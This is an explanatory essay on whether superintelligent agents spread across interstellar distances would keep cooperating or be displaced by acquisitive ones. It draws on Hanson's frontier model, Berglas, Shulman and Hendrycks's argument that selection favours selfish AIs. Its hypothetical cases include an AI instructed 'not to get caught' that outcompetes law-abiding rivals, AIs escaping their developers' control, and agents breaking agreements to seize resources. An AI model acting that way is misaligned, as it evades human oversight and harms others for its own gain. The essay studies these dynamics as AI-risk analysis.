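# Would Competition Among Superintelligent Agents Spread Across Space Erode Cooperation?

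## How one intelligence could become many competing agents

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical artificial mind that outperforms people at nearly every task and pursues aims. No signal travels faster than light, so if such an agent spread across many stars, it could not think as one mind, and its parts would have to make most decisions alone. Writers on the far future disagree about whether the parts would keep working together or whether the ones that took the most would end up holding nearly everything.

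Suppose one agent begins at the Sun and sends copies of itself to five stars, each about five light years from its nearest neighbour. All six agents start with the same aims and the same rule: put a tenth of each star's output into new probes, spend the rest on whatever the agent values, and leave the stars beyond a certain distance alone. Thousands of years later, one agent starts putting nine tenths of its output into probes and sends them beyond that distance. It has become an acquisitive agent, one that puts nearly all its resources into gaining more resources and copying itself. The other five are still restrained agents, which give up some growth for the sake of other aims or because an agreement requires it. The closest of them sees the first launches five years after they happen, and its protest takes another five years to arrive, by which time the probes have been travelling for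 a decade. The five can try to punish the sixth, follow its example, or carry on as before and hold a shrinking share of the settled stars.

### Why distance splits an agent

Light delay is the time a signal takes to travel between two agents, one year for each light year of distance. The table lists three such delays and how long each would seem to a fast digital mind. Nobody knows how fast such a mind would run, so the figure of a thousand times human speed is only an illustration.

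| Distance | One-way delay | Question and answer | The same wait at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 8,400 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

The number of agents could change as fast as their thoughts. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a population of uploads, digital copies of human minds, could double in days or less. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take 8.4 years. At one doubling every ten days, that is time for about 300 doublings, enough to produce more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. The population would run out of hardware long before that, but a colony could grow from a single probe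 to fill a star system while its founder waited for a reply.

Astronomers who search for alien civilisations have met the same problem. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue that a single culture depends on coordination and, as a last resort, coercion, and that both fail over long distances. Europe's overseas colonies grew into distinct cultures, and the home countries kept control of some only at great military expense. Between stars, a ruler could control nothing farther away than light travels in one lifetime, and Wright and colleagues think collective action becomes impossible once the communication delay is a large part of a lifetime or longer than cultures take to change.

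A machine need not die, so the limit set by a lifetime may not apply to it. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012), a paper on the novelist Olaf Stapledon's ideas about space settlement, suggests that cultures lasting hundreds of thousands or millions of years might still form communities between the stars. Digital minds would probably be immortal and so able to wait for an answer, but they would probably also think fast and might change a good deal before it arrived.

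The split could also be partial. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson reasons that because communication is much easier locally than over long distances, minds are more coherent over short distances, and local beliefs and plans have the most influence on local events. Between regions, he expects something like politics, with conflict, persuasion, promises and deals.

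Between galaxies the break can become permanent. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the matter as a budget. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light that leaves today can never get beyond a distance of about 16.6 billion light years, in coordinates that factor out the expansion. A ship that flies a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed spends *R/v* of that budget, and every message between the new colony and home spends another *R*. The farthest colony that can exchange *n* messages with home therefore lies at

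*R* = 16.6*v* / (1 + *vn*) billion light years.

The share of the final settled volume that can send even one signal home is therefore 1/(1 + *v*)³, where *v* is the speed of settlement as a fraction of light speed. The share is one half when *v* is about 0.26, and it falls towards one eighth as *v* approaches 1. This limit doesn't apply to Andromeda, because gravity holds it in the same group of galaxies as the Milky Way, so messages can pass between them indefinitely. The nearest large galaxy outside the group, six million light years away, would get about 2,770 messages in all of future time, and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster would get about 70.

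Fragmentation is the splitting of one agent into several that decide independently, in this case because signals take years or longer to pass between its parts. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), an engineering study, warns that the descendants of settlers might return better armed after a few million years apart and destroy the original civilisation to take its planet. The study argues that this danger grows with time and with every split. It ranks the danger above that of one astronomical disaster destroying an undivided civilisation, because such disasters are predictable and the development of civilisations is not. It concludes that a civilisation which must move should move all at once, which is not an option for an agent that wants the resources of many stars.

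### When a divided agent is still one power

Agents can decide separately without being rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

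Light delay makes both powers harder to exercise from a centre, but the definition of a singleton does not require one. Bostrom allows that a singleton might consist of many separate agents that have come to hold the same basic values, or that all follow a moral code which rewards those who follow it. For space, he proposes giving every colonising probe a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would be that all progeny must have the same desire. He calls holding a singleton together across cosmic distances "at root a technical problem", and adds that a cautious singleton could put off wide settlement until it had solved it.

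Because of physical limits, the parts of a spread-out agent must act without consulting each other. Whether they become competitors depends on how faithful the copies are at first, how faithful they remain, and what each one wants.

### What natural selection requires

Selection occurs when the make-up of a population changes because some kinds of member grow or copy themselves faster than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members differ (variation), they pass their differences on to their offspring or copies (inheritance), and the differences affect how fast each kind grows or multiplies. None of these conditions requires genes, and an essay in Time on the Darwinian case for worrying about AI extends the same principles to economies and technologies.

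The six copies in the example meet all three conditions once one of them changes its policy. That copy differs from the others, its probes carry its new programme, and it launches more probes. The process would stop if any one condition were missing. Perfect copying with no later changes would leave no variation. If every new colony reverted to the original programme, none would inherit the change. If no unclaimed stars remained and holders could defend what they had, building more probes would bring no advantage.

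These conditions do not determine which traits win. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Darwinian warnings about AI, points out that when intelligent agents with foresight do the selecting, they can select for docility and against aggression. It grants that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. A founding agent could control which of its copies reproduce for a while, but light delay weakens supervision. Control within one region may not be enough either. Bostrom argues that if several independent powers exist, selection also acts among them, against any that hold back.

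### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation can fail through selection, which requires no decisions, or because agents decide to end it. The standard model of the second kind of failure is the prisoner's dilemma, named for a story in which the police question two suspects separately. In the version below, agents A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or to grab unclaimed stars. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

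| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by restraint. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by restraint. A gets more by grabbing either way, and the same holds for B, so both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint. Grabbing is a form of defection, which means breaking an agreement or declining to cooperate for one's own gain.

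Repetition changes the calculation because an agent that grabs can lose future cooperation. Suppose each agent restrains itself until the other grabs, then grabs in every later round. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Continued restraint by both agents is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to each. An agent that grabs first gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is worth at least as much when *w* is one half or more.

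Light delay makes each round longer. A defector keeps its gain until its victim has seen the breach and the response has arrived, which takes at least one round trip. An agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values a gain about 69 years away half as much as the same gain today. It would keep a bargain with the nearest star, where the round trip takes 8.4 years, but break one with the far side of the galaxy. It would need a discount rate below about 0.00035 per cent a year to keep the second bargain. That is tiny by human standards, but there is no obvious reason why an artificial agent could not have such a rate, or not discount the future at all.

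Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If two agents each expect the other to grab in every round, each does best by grabbing in every round too. And if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

### Erosion by choice and erosion by selection

Cooperation could erode in two ways. Agents that used to restrain themselves may decide to defect. Or restrained agents may become a shrinking share of the population because others grow faster, even if no agent changes its policy. The rise of farming looks like an example of this second process, erosion by selection. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers, whose land fed more people, displaced hunter-gatherers over thousands of years, although early farmers were worse fed and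 more often ill. Some hunter-gatherers took up farming, but many died or moved away, and no one chose the outcome for humanity as a whole.

A remedy for erosion by choice may not stop erosion by unequal growth. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the restrained one grows by 1 per cent a century while the acquisitive one grows by 2 per cent. The restrained agent holds a third of the total after 7,000 years and a tenth of 1 per cent after 70,000. A pact against raiding each other's stars, with punishment so certain that neither ever raids, would prevent erosion by choice. The restrained agent's share would still fall to a tenth of 1 per cent, because the pact does not limit growth.

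The reverse remedy is to make the two agents exact copies that grow at the same rate, so that selection can't favor either one. If each cares only about its own region, the payoffs in the table still apply and each still gains by grabbing. Some decision theorists hold that exact copies should cooperate, since each can expect the other to choose as it does, but the example assumes that each takes the other's choice as given. A pact that capped growth would address both problems, but only if it bound every agent, including any that never signed.

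The growth rates in the example could not last forever. Bostrom notes that settlement spreading at a fixed speed brings in new resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying is exponential. The example also leaves the restrained agent about a thousand times richer than it began. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat, a falling share of a growing total, from one in which the loser is stripped of what it has and dies out. He considers even the milder kind a disaster because the fast growers use up resources that others would have put to better ends. He also doubts that slow growers could keep their property in the long run.

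Expecting the second route can also set off the first. Bostrom suggests that powers that foresee being outgrown may abandon restraint in advance, producing the effects of selection long before selection has had time to act.

### Losing cooperation and losing values

Whether agents cooperate is separate from whether they keep their aims. Two copies might both keep exactly the founder's aim of filling space with happy lives, each in its own region, and still go to war over the star between them. Or all the copies might keep a treaty for a million years while their aims gradually change into something the founder would have hated. Such a change in an agent's aims, over time or from one copy to the next, is called value drift.

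Competition can cause agents' values to drift, as well as cause conflict. Assadi notes that if competition changes what the competitors value, a later chance to stop it comes too late to undo the change, because the agents choosing the future already want something else. Olson observes that settlement would continue through any amount of drift, as long as each new colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy. A founder that cares about results could find peaceful copies with changed values a worse outcome than copies that fight each other but keep its values.

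### Three answers

Berglas (2014), in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, expects any agent that drops every aim except acquiring resources to displace the rest. Hanson expects similar selection among colonists racing outward into space.

Another argument is that restrained agents can keep pace, because they can expand first and use the resources for their other aims later. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* recounts Carl Shulman's 2012 argument that agents who want to fill space with happy lives would grab territory almost as readily as agents who want only to expand.

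The remaining view is that superintelligent agents could reach and keep an agreement where human rivals, such as cartel members, often fail. Assadi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, but is not fully convinced.

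## The case that acquisitive agents take over

Berglas imagines superintelligent agents that all make paperclips, the standard example of a goal with no value to anyone else. A random event or programming error removes this goal from one of them, leaving it with only the goal of existing. Because it no longer spends resources on paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them all. Eventually it breaks up into several competing agents, and the process can start again.

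Berglas compares an agent's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilful person can keep it upright for a long time, but some small disturbance will eventually knock it over, and it never stands up again by itself. Accidents could also work in the other direction, giving an agent that wanted only to exist a desire for paperclips. But that agent would then have to spend resources on them and would lose ground to agents that didn't, so agents without the desire would spread even if accidents added it as often as they removed it.

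Berglas argues against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence. He thinks that existence is the only ultimate goal and that every other goal serves it. On this view, apple trees make apples because people look after trees that do. A paperclip machine makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise switch it off. Once nobody can switch it off, making paperclips uses up resources without helping it survive.

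Berglas conflates which minds are possible with which ones last. The orthogonality thesis is about the first, so he could be right about selection without refuting it. His argument also needs a stronger goal than "existing", because an agent that cared only about its own survival might fortify one star and stay there. To displace the others, the variant has to grow and copy itself, so the argument works better with an acquisitive agent than with a cautious one.

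Berglas accepts that selection would not apply to a single agent without rivals, but he doubts that it would stay single. If any part of it began to improve itself, he argues, that part would come to dominate the rest. Software consists of replaceable components, and a better theorem prover replaces the old one, whether a person or the agent itself makes the swap. He also describes a computer system that becomes isolated for a while, develops differently and turns into a separate agent. If an agent were spread across space, the part in each star system would be isolated for years at a time.

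He expects such agents to cooperate when it benefits them and to protect their reputations. But he thinks they would need each other much less than people do. A person who wants more work done has to deal with other people, whereas an agent could take over a rival's hardware and run its own mind on it.

### How a small advantage adds up

Berglas gives no figures, but a simple sum shows how small the saving could be. Suppose the holdings of restrained agents grow at a rate *r* per year and those of acquisitive agents at *r* + *s*. Over *t* years, the odds (the ratio of acquisitive to restrained holdings) multiply by

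e^(*st*).

The common rate *r* cancels out, so only the growth advantage *s* matters. If an agent that reinvested everything would grow by 1 per cent a year, one that spends a hundredth of its output on paperclips would grow by 0.99 per cent, so the advantage *s* of dropping the paperclips is 0.0001 a year. The table starts with one acquisitive agent in a million.

| Years since the change | Acquisitive share of all holdings |
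|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million |
| 46,000 | one in 10,000 |
| 92,000 | 1 per cent |
| 138,000 | 50 per cent |
| 184,000 | 99 per cent |

The acquisitive agents hold less than 1 per cent of the total for the first two thirds of the time they take to reach parity, and the restrained ones might not notice a trend during that time. The rarity of acquisitive agents at the start gives little protection, because making them a million times rarer only doubles the wait. A variant that started at one in a trillion would reach parity in 276,000 years. The size of the advantage, *s*, matters more, since cutting it tenfold makes the wait ten times longer.

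### Why the race is at the frontier

This sum is flawed because nothing can grow by 1 per cent a year for 138,000 years. An acquisitive agent's holdings would multiply by 10^600 in that time, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. An agent that began with a single atom would own all of them after about 18,400 years.

The speed of light sets a much tighter limit. If settlement spreads outward at a fixed speed *v*, the settled region is a ball of radius *vt*, and its volume is

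(4/3)π(*vt*)³.

The volume of the settled region grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth, as a fraction of the whole, is 3/*t*. After 30,000 years the region is growing by 0.01 per cent a year, which is no more than the advantage *s* in the example, and after a million years by 0.0003 per cent. The average agent can't expand its territory any faster than this, however single-minded it is.

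Exponential selection could therefore continue in the interior only if agents took resources from each other. That would be difficult under a defence advantage, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If agents don't take resources from each other, most selection happens at the frontier, the outer edge of settlement, beyond which resources are unclaimed.

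Speed matters most at the frontier. A lineage that advances 1 per cent faster than the rest will be 1,000 light years ahead by the time the others have covered 100,000, and it will have had first choice of the stars along the way. The slower lineages could reach 97 per cent of the same volume in the same time, but that doesn't help them much if the first to arrive at a star keeps it.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

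Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built an economic model of such a race. Space in the model is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later spends its resources on launching new seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis, so each one goes to whoever lands first.

Let *R* be the resources a colony has built up by launch time, after it has paid for its launch site, and let *C* be the cost of one more seed. The colony can then launch *N* = *R*/*C* seeds. Some of them break down on the way or hit grains of dust. Let *A* be the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip on average. The number of surviving seeds that each colony delivers to the next generation is then

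*G* = *N*/*A* = *R*/(*C*·*A*).

At the edge, the lineage that advances fastest wins, even if another has a higher *G* and so more offspring. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds after a century of growth, and one seed in 100 survives a flight of 10 light years at half the speed of light. *G* is 10, a generation lasts 120 years, and the lineage advances at about 8 per cent of light speed. A second lineage has the same technology but sends its seeds 15 light years. With the same risk per light year, only one seed in 1,000 survives, so *G* is 1. But each generation covers 15 light years in 130 years, so the lineage advances at nearly 12 per cent of light speed. After 10,000 years it is about 320 light years ahead of the first.

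A lineage with *G* above 1 has more surviving seeds than it needs to persist, so it can accept fewer survivors in exchange for speed by launching earlier or flying farther. Lineages that do this pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can continue until *G* falls to 1, below which a lineage dies out. Hanson concludes that at a stable leading edge, on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony.

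The winners' other habits follow from the same reasoning. They will give up many seeds to make the rest tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, a million seeds are worth as much as a trillion that are half as tough. They wait to launch until growth at home starts to slow. They are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but discount any that leave them behind it. A colony that left nearby stars alone, or used part of its output for art, would have fewer seeds to trade for speed and would fall behind.

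Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, so the settled region ends up largely empty, with most of its starlight and matter unused. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light, as he would expect if a wave of colonists had once passed through. The model also predicts a wall of activity somewhere in the distance and a local shortage of whatever resources support the fastest growth. Nobody had yet looked for either, and the sky would also look empty if no wave had ever started.

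The model depends on these assumptions:

- Colonists' aims vary or can change, and colonies are free to act on them.
- The wave travels far enough for selection to settle behaviour at the edge before it meets another wave.
- The first seed to land at an empty oasis gets it, and differences in the cost of defending oases do not matter.
- Technology has stopped changing, and all colonists share it.
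- Only one kind of resource matters, and oases are alike and evenly spread. (Hanson later lets them differ, and most of his results still hold.)
- The space between oases is uniform, without clumps of dust around galaxies.
- Seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, and each can attempt only one landing.
- Colonists are neutral about risk, so a one-in-ten chance of ten surviving seeds is as good to them as one certain survivor.

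Hanson says little about slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left, and he thinks this may be his most serious omission. A second wave from the same origin at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume. He also acknowledges leaving out property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies, so his model can't show that coordination would fail.

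### When the centre loses its hold

A decade later, Hanson asked when coordination would fail. He grants that a strong and stable central government could in principle give all colonists nearly the same personality for a million years. Each colonist would work to prevent variation in its neighbours, descendants and future self. Colonisation would then be slow if they all wanted it to be.

The critical period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. At first the centre has the advantage, because its economy and technology are still improving quickly. Richer and better-equipped forces can set out later and overrun a few deviants who left early. That advantage fades as growth and innovation at the centre slow down, and eventually everyone has the same technology. The farther an agent is behind the frontier, the less it can then affect what happens there. Long-range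 weapons also become easier to dodge with distance, because the target has more time to move unpredictably. In his words, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle" once enough colonists with varied personalities are so far away and moving so fast that neither threats nor rewards from the centre affect them.

On this account, a singleton that secured its colonists' loyalty before its own growth slowed might never face the problem. If it tried to impose order only after settlers had left, it would probably be too late, unless it still had much better technology than they did.

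The 2008 chapter also revises the 1998 model's prediction that mostly ruins remain behind the frontier. A lineage can stay competitive while giving a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stop advancing and settle. Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavors this, and a few such colonists could refill a whole region. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than the conqueror would gain, so the settlers can hold their stars indefinitely. How they behave depends on fairly arbitrary features of the lineage that left them there.

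That weakens the takeover argument considerably. Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. If its inhabitants no longer race, they can spend their resources on other things and may be able to live peacefully with their neighbours. The race would determine whose descendants they are, but would have much less influence on how they live. Hanson leaves open whether local selection might later favour some kinds of behaviour in settled regions over others.

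Hanson suggests that intense competition in the race could still select for extreme cooperation within what he calls threads, which are lines of related colonies running from the interior to the frontier. Members of a thread would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. Threads would compete with each other, and those that cooperated better internally would slowly take over more of the frontier.

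He has limited confidence in this argument, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He considers three conditions the most important: personalities must be stable enough from one generation to the next, they must vary enough, and there must be enough generations of colonisation. The first two are Lewontin's conditions of inheritance and variation. The third depends on how far colonists travel in each hop. A wave crossing 100,000 light years needs only ten generations if each hop covers 10,000 light years, but nearly 7,000 if each covers 15, as in the example above, which leaves plenty of room for selection.

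### What selection would remove

The losses could go beyond unclaimed stars. Bostrom describes two futures in which selection among digital minds removes traits that people value because those traits use too many resources. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads begin to buy abilities that they used to have themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are outcompeted by more efficient uploads. The result could be an advanced society with enormous wealth and no conscious being to benefit from it.

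In the second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone to survive or multiply. Success comes from endless repetitive labour aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Both futures seem far-fetched partly because people today don't behave in the ways selection favours. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Bostrom explains that human tastes evolved under other conditions and have not caught up. Populations can grow quickly where culture favours large families. Women in the Hutterite religious sect, which rejects birth control, have nine children on average. Because humans reproduce slowly, the mismatch can last a long time. It might disappear far sooner among digital minds, which could copy themselves much faster.

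Play and art might survive as displays of quality that are hard to fake, just as the peacock's wasteful tail survives because only a healthy bird can support one. Bostrom doubts this argument for several reasons. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which digital minds may not need. Digital minds could also prove their qualities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

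Bostrom suggests that a government could change incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their full range of abilities. It would still benefit from outsourcing where the returns are highest. Because selection also acts between regions, he thinks only a singleton could sustain the policy for long. He argues that preventing unwanted variants from arising would not be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. This argument is weaker for an agent that spreads from a single origin, since all its copies start with the same aims.

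Bostrom uses both scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution will go on producing things worth having, but he doesn't predict either one. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the default course is bad. The scenarios also require that the valued traits put agents at a competitive disadvantage. If consciousness helped minds plan or learn, selection would preserve it.

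### The argument applied to AI on Earth

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the argument to companies and armies. He reasons that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, which requires no bad intent. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions.

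AIs could meet Lewontin's three conditions without anything like birth. Many AIs exist, and they differ. Developers build each version on earlier ones or imitate successful rivals, which is enough for inheritance. Users also copy some systems more than others. In Hendrycks's example of how restraint could be a disadvantage, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has more options, so on average it does better. He adds that the number of generations is what matters, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime.

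Hendrycks also points to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of any trait changes in a population. In one common form it reads

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Let *z* be how restrained an agent is and *w* how many copies it leaves, counting itself if it survives. A bar marks an average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in average restraint from one generation to the next. The covariance term is the effect of selection, which is negative if restrained agents leave fewer copies. Δ*z* is the difference in restraint between an agent and its copies, so the last term covers everything that happens in copying, including errors and repairs. Selection lowers average restraint only if repairs do not make up the loss. In the earlier example, where *s* is 0.0001, finding and reversing each acquisitive change in less than 10,000 years on average would be enough.

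*The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. Those conditions hold in a dog breeder's kennel as well as in a jungle, and a kennel dog that bites people is likely to die or at least to have no puppies. According to the paper, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. The paper distinguishes domestication from blind selection by who controls reproduction, a test it borrows from biology. By that test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill just as breeders have produced fighting dogs.

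Competition between companies does not automatically make technology more dangerous. *The Selfish Machine* gives the example of aviation, which became much safer as airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety. The paper concedes that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand less about how it works.

This is a good objection to Hendrycks, but it is weaker across interstellar distances. A colony 1,000 light years from its founder comes close to what the paper calls "going feral", when animals or AIs escape their breeders and control their own reproduction. The paper also casts doubt on whether superintelligent agents would submit to blind selection, since they could plan their own development. But an agent's plan for its own copies doesn't control what other agents' copies do. If one agent plans to grow and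 its neighbour plans to hold back, the first still ends up with more, even though both used foresight. Foresight would prevent selection only if the agents planned together or all happened to make the same choice.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, presents a more recent version of this argument. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but doubts that it would win. Berglas described the disadvantage of having to make paperclips, and lumpenspace adds the disadvantages of having the goal at all. As an agent learns more, its picture of the world changes, and it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means in the new picture. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly don't have to do either.

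The essay also differs from Berglas on which agents win. It predicts that selection will favour agents that value intelligence itself, because intelligence, unlike a claw, helps in every setting. One reader objected that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly and adopt each other's tricks might beat a few clever ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Hanson's frontier model gives this objection some support, because selection there rewards whatever moves fastest, and once technology has stopped improving, extra intelligence may be one more luxury.

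Carrying a goal could also slow an agent's growth too little to matter, although acting on it by making the paperclips would take far more resources. The essay gives no estimate of how much carrying the goal would slow growth. If it reduced growth by one ten-billionth, and growth were 1 per cent a year, a rival without the goal that started at one in a million would need about 14 trillion years to reach parity, which is a thousand times the present age of the universe.

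*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even a lone ruler would face pressure to be more intelligent, because it would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. This resembles Berglas's claim that a single agent is unstable, but it is more modest, since a ruler that has to stay intelligent could still have a goal like making paperclips. The author concedes that an agent with a fixed goal might lock it in before selection has time to act, and calls this the real crux.

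### What the case needs

The versions differ in detail, but the general case for takeover rests on six premises. The first three are Lewontin's conditions applied to restraint.

1. Acquisitive agents appear, whether through copying errors, redesign or learning, or because some were there from the start.
2. Their copies inherit the trait, and safeguards against value drift do not remove it faster than it spreads.
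3. Restraint slows an agent down during the race itself. This would be false if, as Shulman argued, agents with other aims could expand first and pursue those aims later.
4. Acquisitive agents have something to take. Either unclaimed resources last long enough for a small lead to grow, or agents can seize occupied stars at a profit.
5. No other agent or alliance can stop the acquisitive ones, buy them off or hold them to an agreement across the light delay, and nobody behind them can overtake them with better technology.
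6. The winners' descendants remain acquisitive after the frontier has moved on. If they do not, the fastest lineages may own most of space and still cooperate within it.

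## The case that restrained agents can keep pace

The takeover argument assumes that restraint slows an agent during the race. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued that this is false for agents that want to fill space with something, because they can wait until nothing is left to claim before they start filling it. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". If this argument is right, such agents can survive without an agreement.

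### Racing first and spending later

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both use self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use resources to create happy lives.

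The Eudaimonians' probes are at a disadvantage during the race because they carry extra instructions. Each probe needs an artificial mind, star charts and a library of engineering, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that, and could be as simple as a command to obey later orders. Data storage is also a small part of a probe that carries engines, shielding and factories, so Shulman supposes that the instructions might slow travel by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by 0.01 light years, or about four days at near light speed.

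A four-day lead could still matter if whoever lands first keeps the star. Shulman replies that chance would matter far more, because stars are unevenly spaced and some probes will hit debris or pass too close to an exploding star. Suppose both sides aim for the same star, and each side's arrival time varies at random with a standard deviation of one year. With a four-day lead, the Locusts would arrive first only 50.3 per cent of the time.

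The expansion of space limits the race to about 16.6 billion light years, so Locusts with a small enough speed advantage would never overtake the Eudaimonians. If the civilisations start 10 light years apart, Locusts that are faster by a trillionth would need to travel 10 trillion light years to make up that distance, which is about 600 times the limit. Without the limit, in an endless universe full of unclaimed stars, any speed advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything.

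The same calculation shows that the Eudaimonians have little margin. Over 10 billion light years, a handicap of one part in a billion adds up to 10 light years, enough to cancel their head start towards the stars on their own side. If the two civilisations began in galaxies a million light years apart, the Eudaimonians could tolerate a handicap of one part in 10,000. The handicap from stored instructions is within either limit, but the handicap from using 1 per cent of every star's output for happy lives during the race might not be.

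Hanson agreed in the comments on Shulman's essay that the strategy could work for agents that control much of the frontier at the start, if they compete as hard as everyone else and use a star only once it is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

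Shulman seems to be right about this. A probe whose goal is to create happy lives eventually, no matter when, would have no temptation to resist, unlike a person who put off all enjoyment for a billion years. It also wouldn't need news from the frontier, because it could calculate from the expansion of space when the last unclaimed galaxy had passed out of range. Its program might change along the way, but probes can compare copies and correct errors.

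### What speed costs

The Eudaimonians also have to match whatever the Locusts burn for speed. Shulman suggests that Locusts might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with one chance in 10 trillion of catching up with the frontier. Or they might turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes and use what they learn to make the leaders a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would copy such measures as long as the territory they gained was worth more than the resources they burned. Shulman expects them to cut back well before the end, because each burned star gains them less new territory as space fills up, and burning the last stars would gain them none.

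How much they would have to burn depends on the price of speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates it for civilisations that can turn matter into energy without loss. Suppose one builds a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them. Setting the energy from the burned mass equal to the kinetic energy of the probes gives

γ = 1/*f* and *v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *v* is the speed of the probes, *c* is the speed of light, and γ is a moving probe's total energy divided by its energy at rest.

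| Share of mass burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Years behind a light beam after 1,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 44 per cent | 1,290 |
| 50 per cent | 87 per cent | 155 |
| 90 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 5 |
| 99 per cent | 99.995 per cent | 0.05 |

Burning 90 per cent of the mass instead of half saves 150 years on a trip of 1,000 light years. Burning 99 per cent saves only five more years and leaves a tenth as much mass for the probes themselves. A probe also has to stop when it arrives. Even with a perfect rocket, it must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from 87 per cent of light speed, and 20 times to stop from 99.5 per cent.

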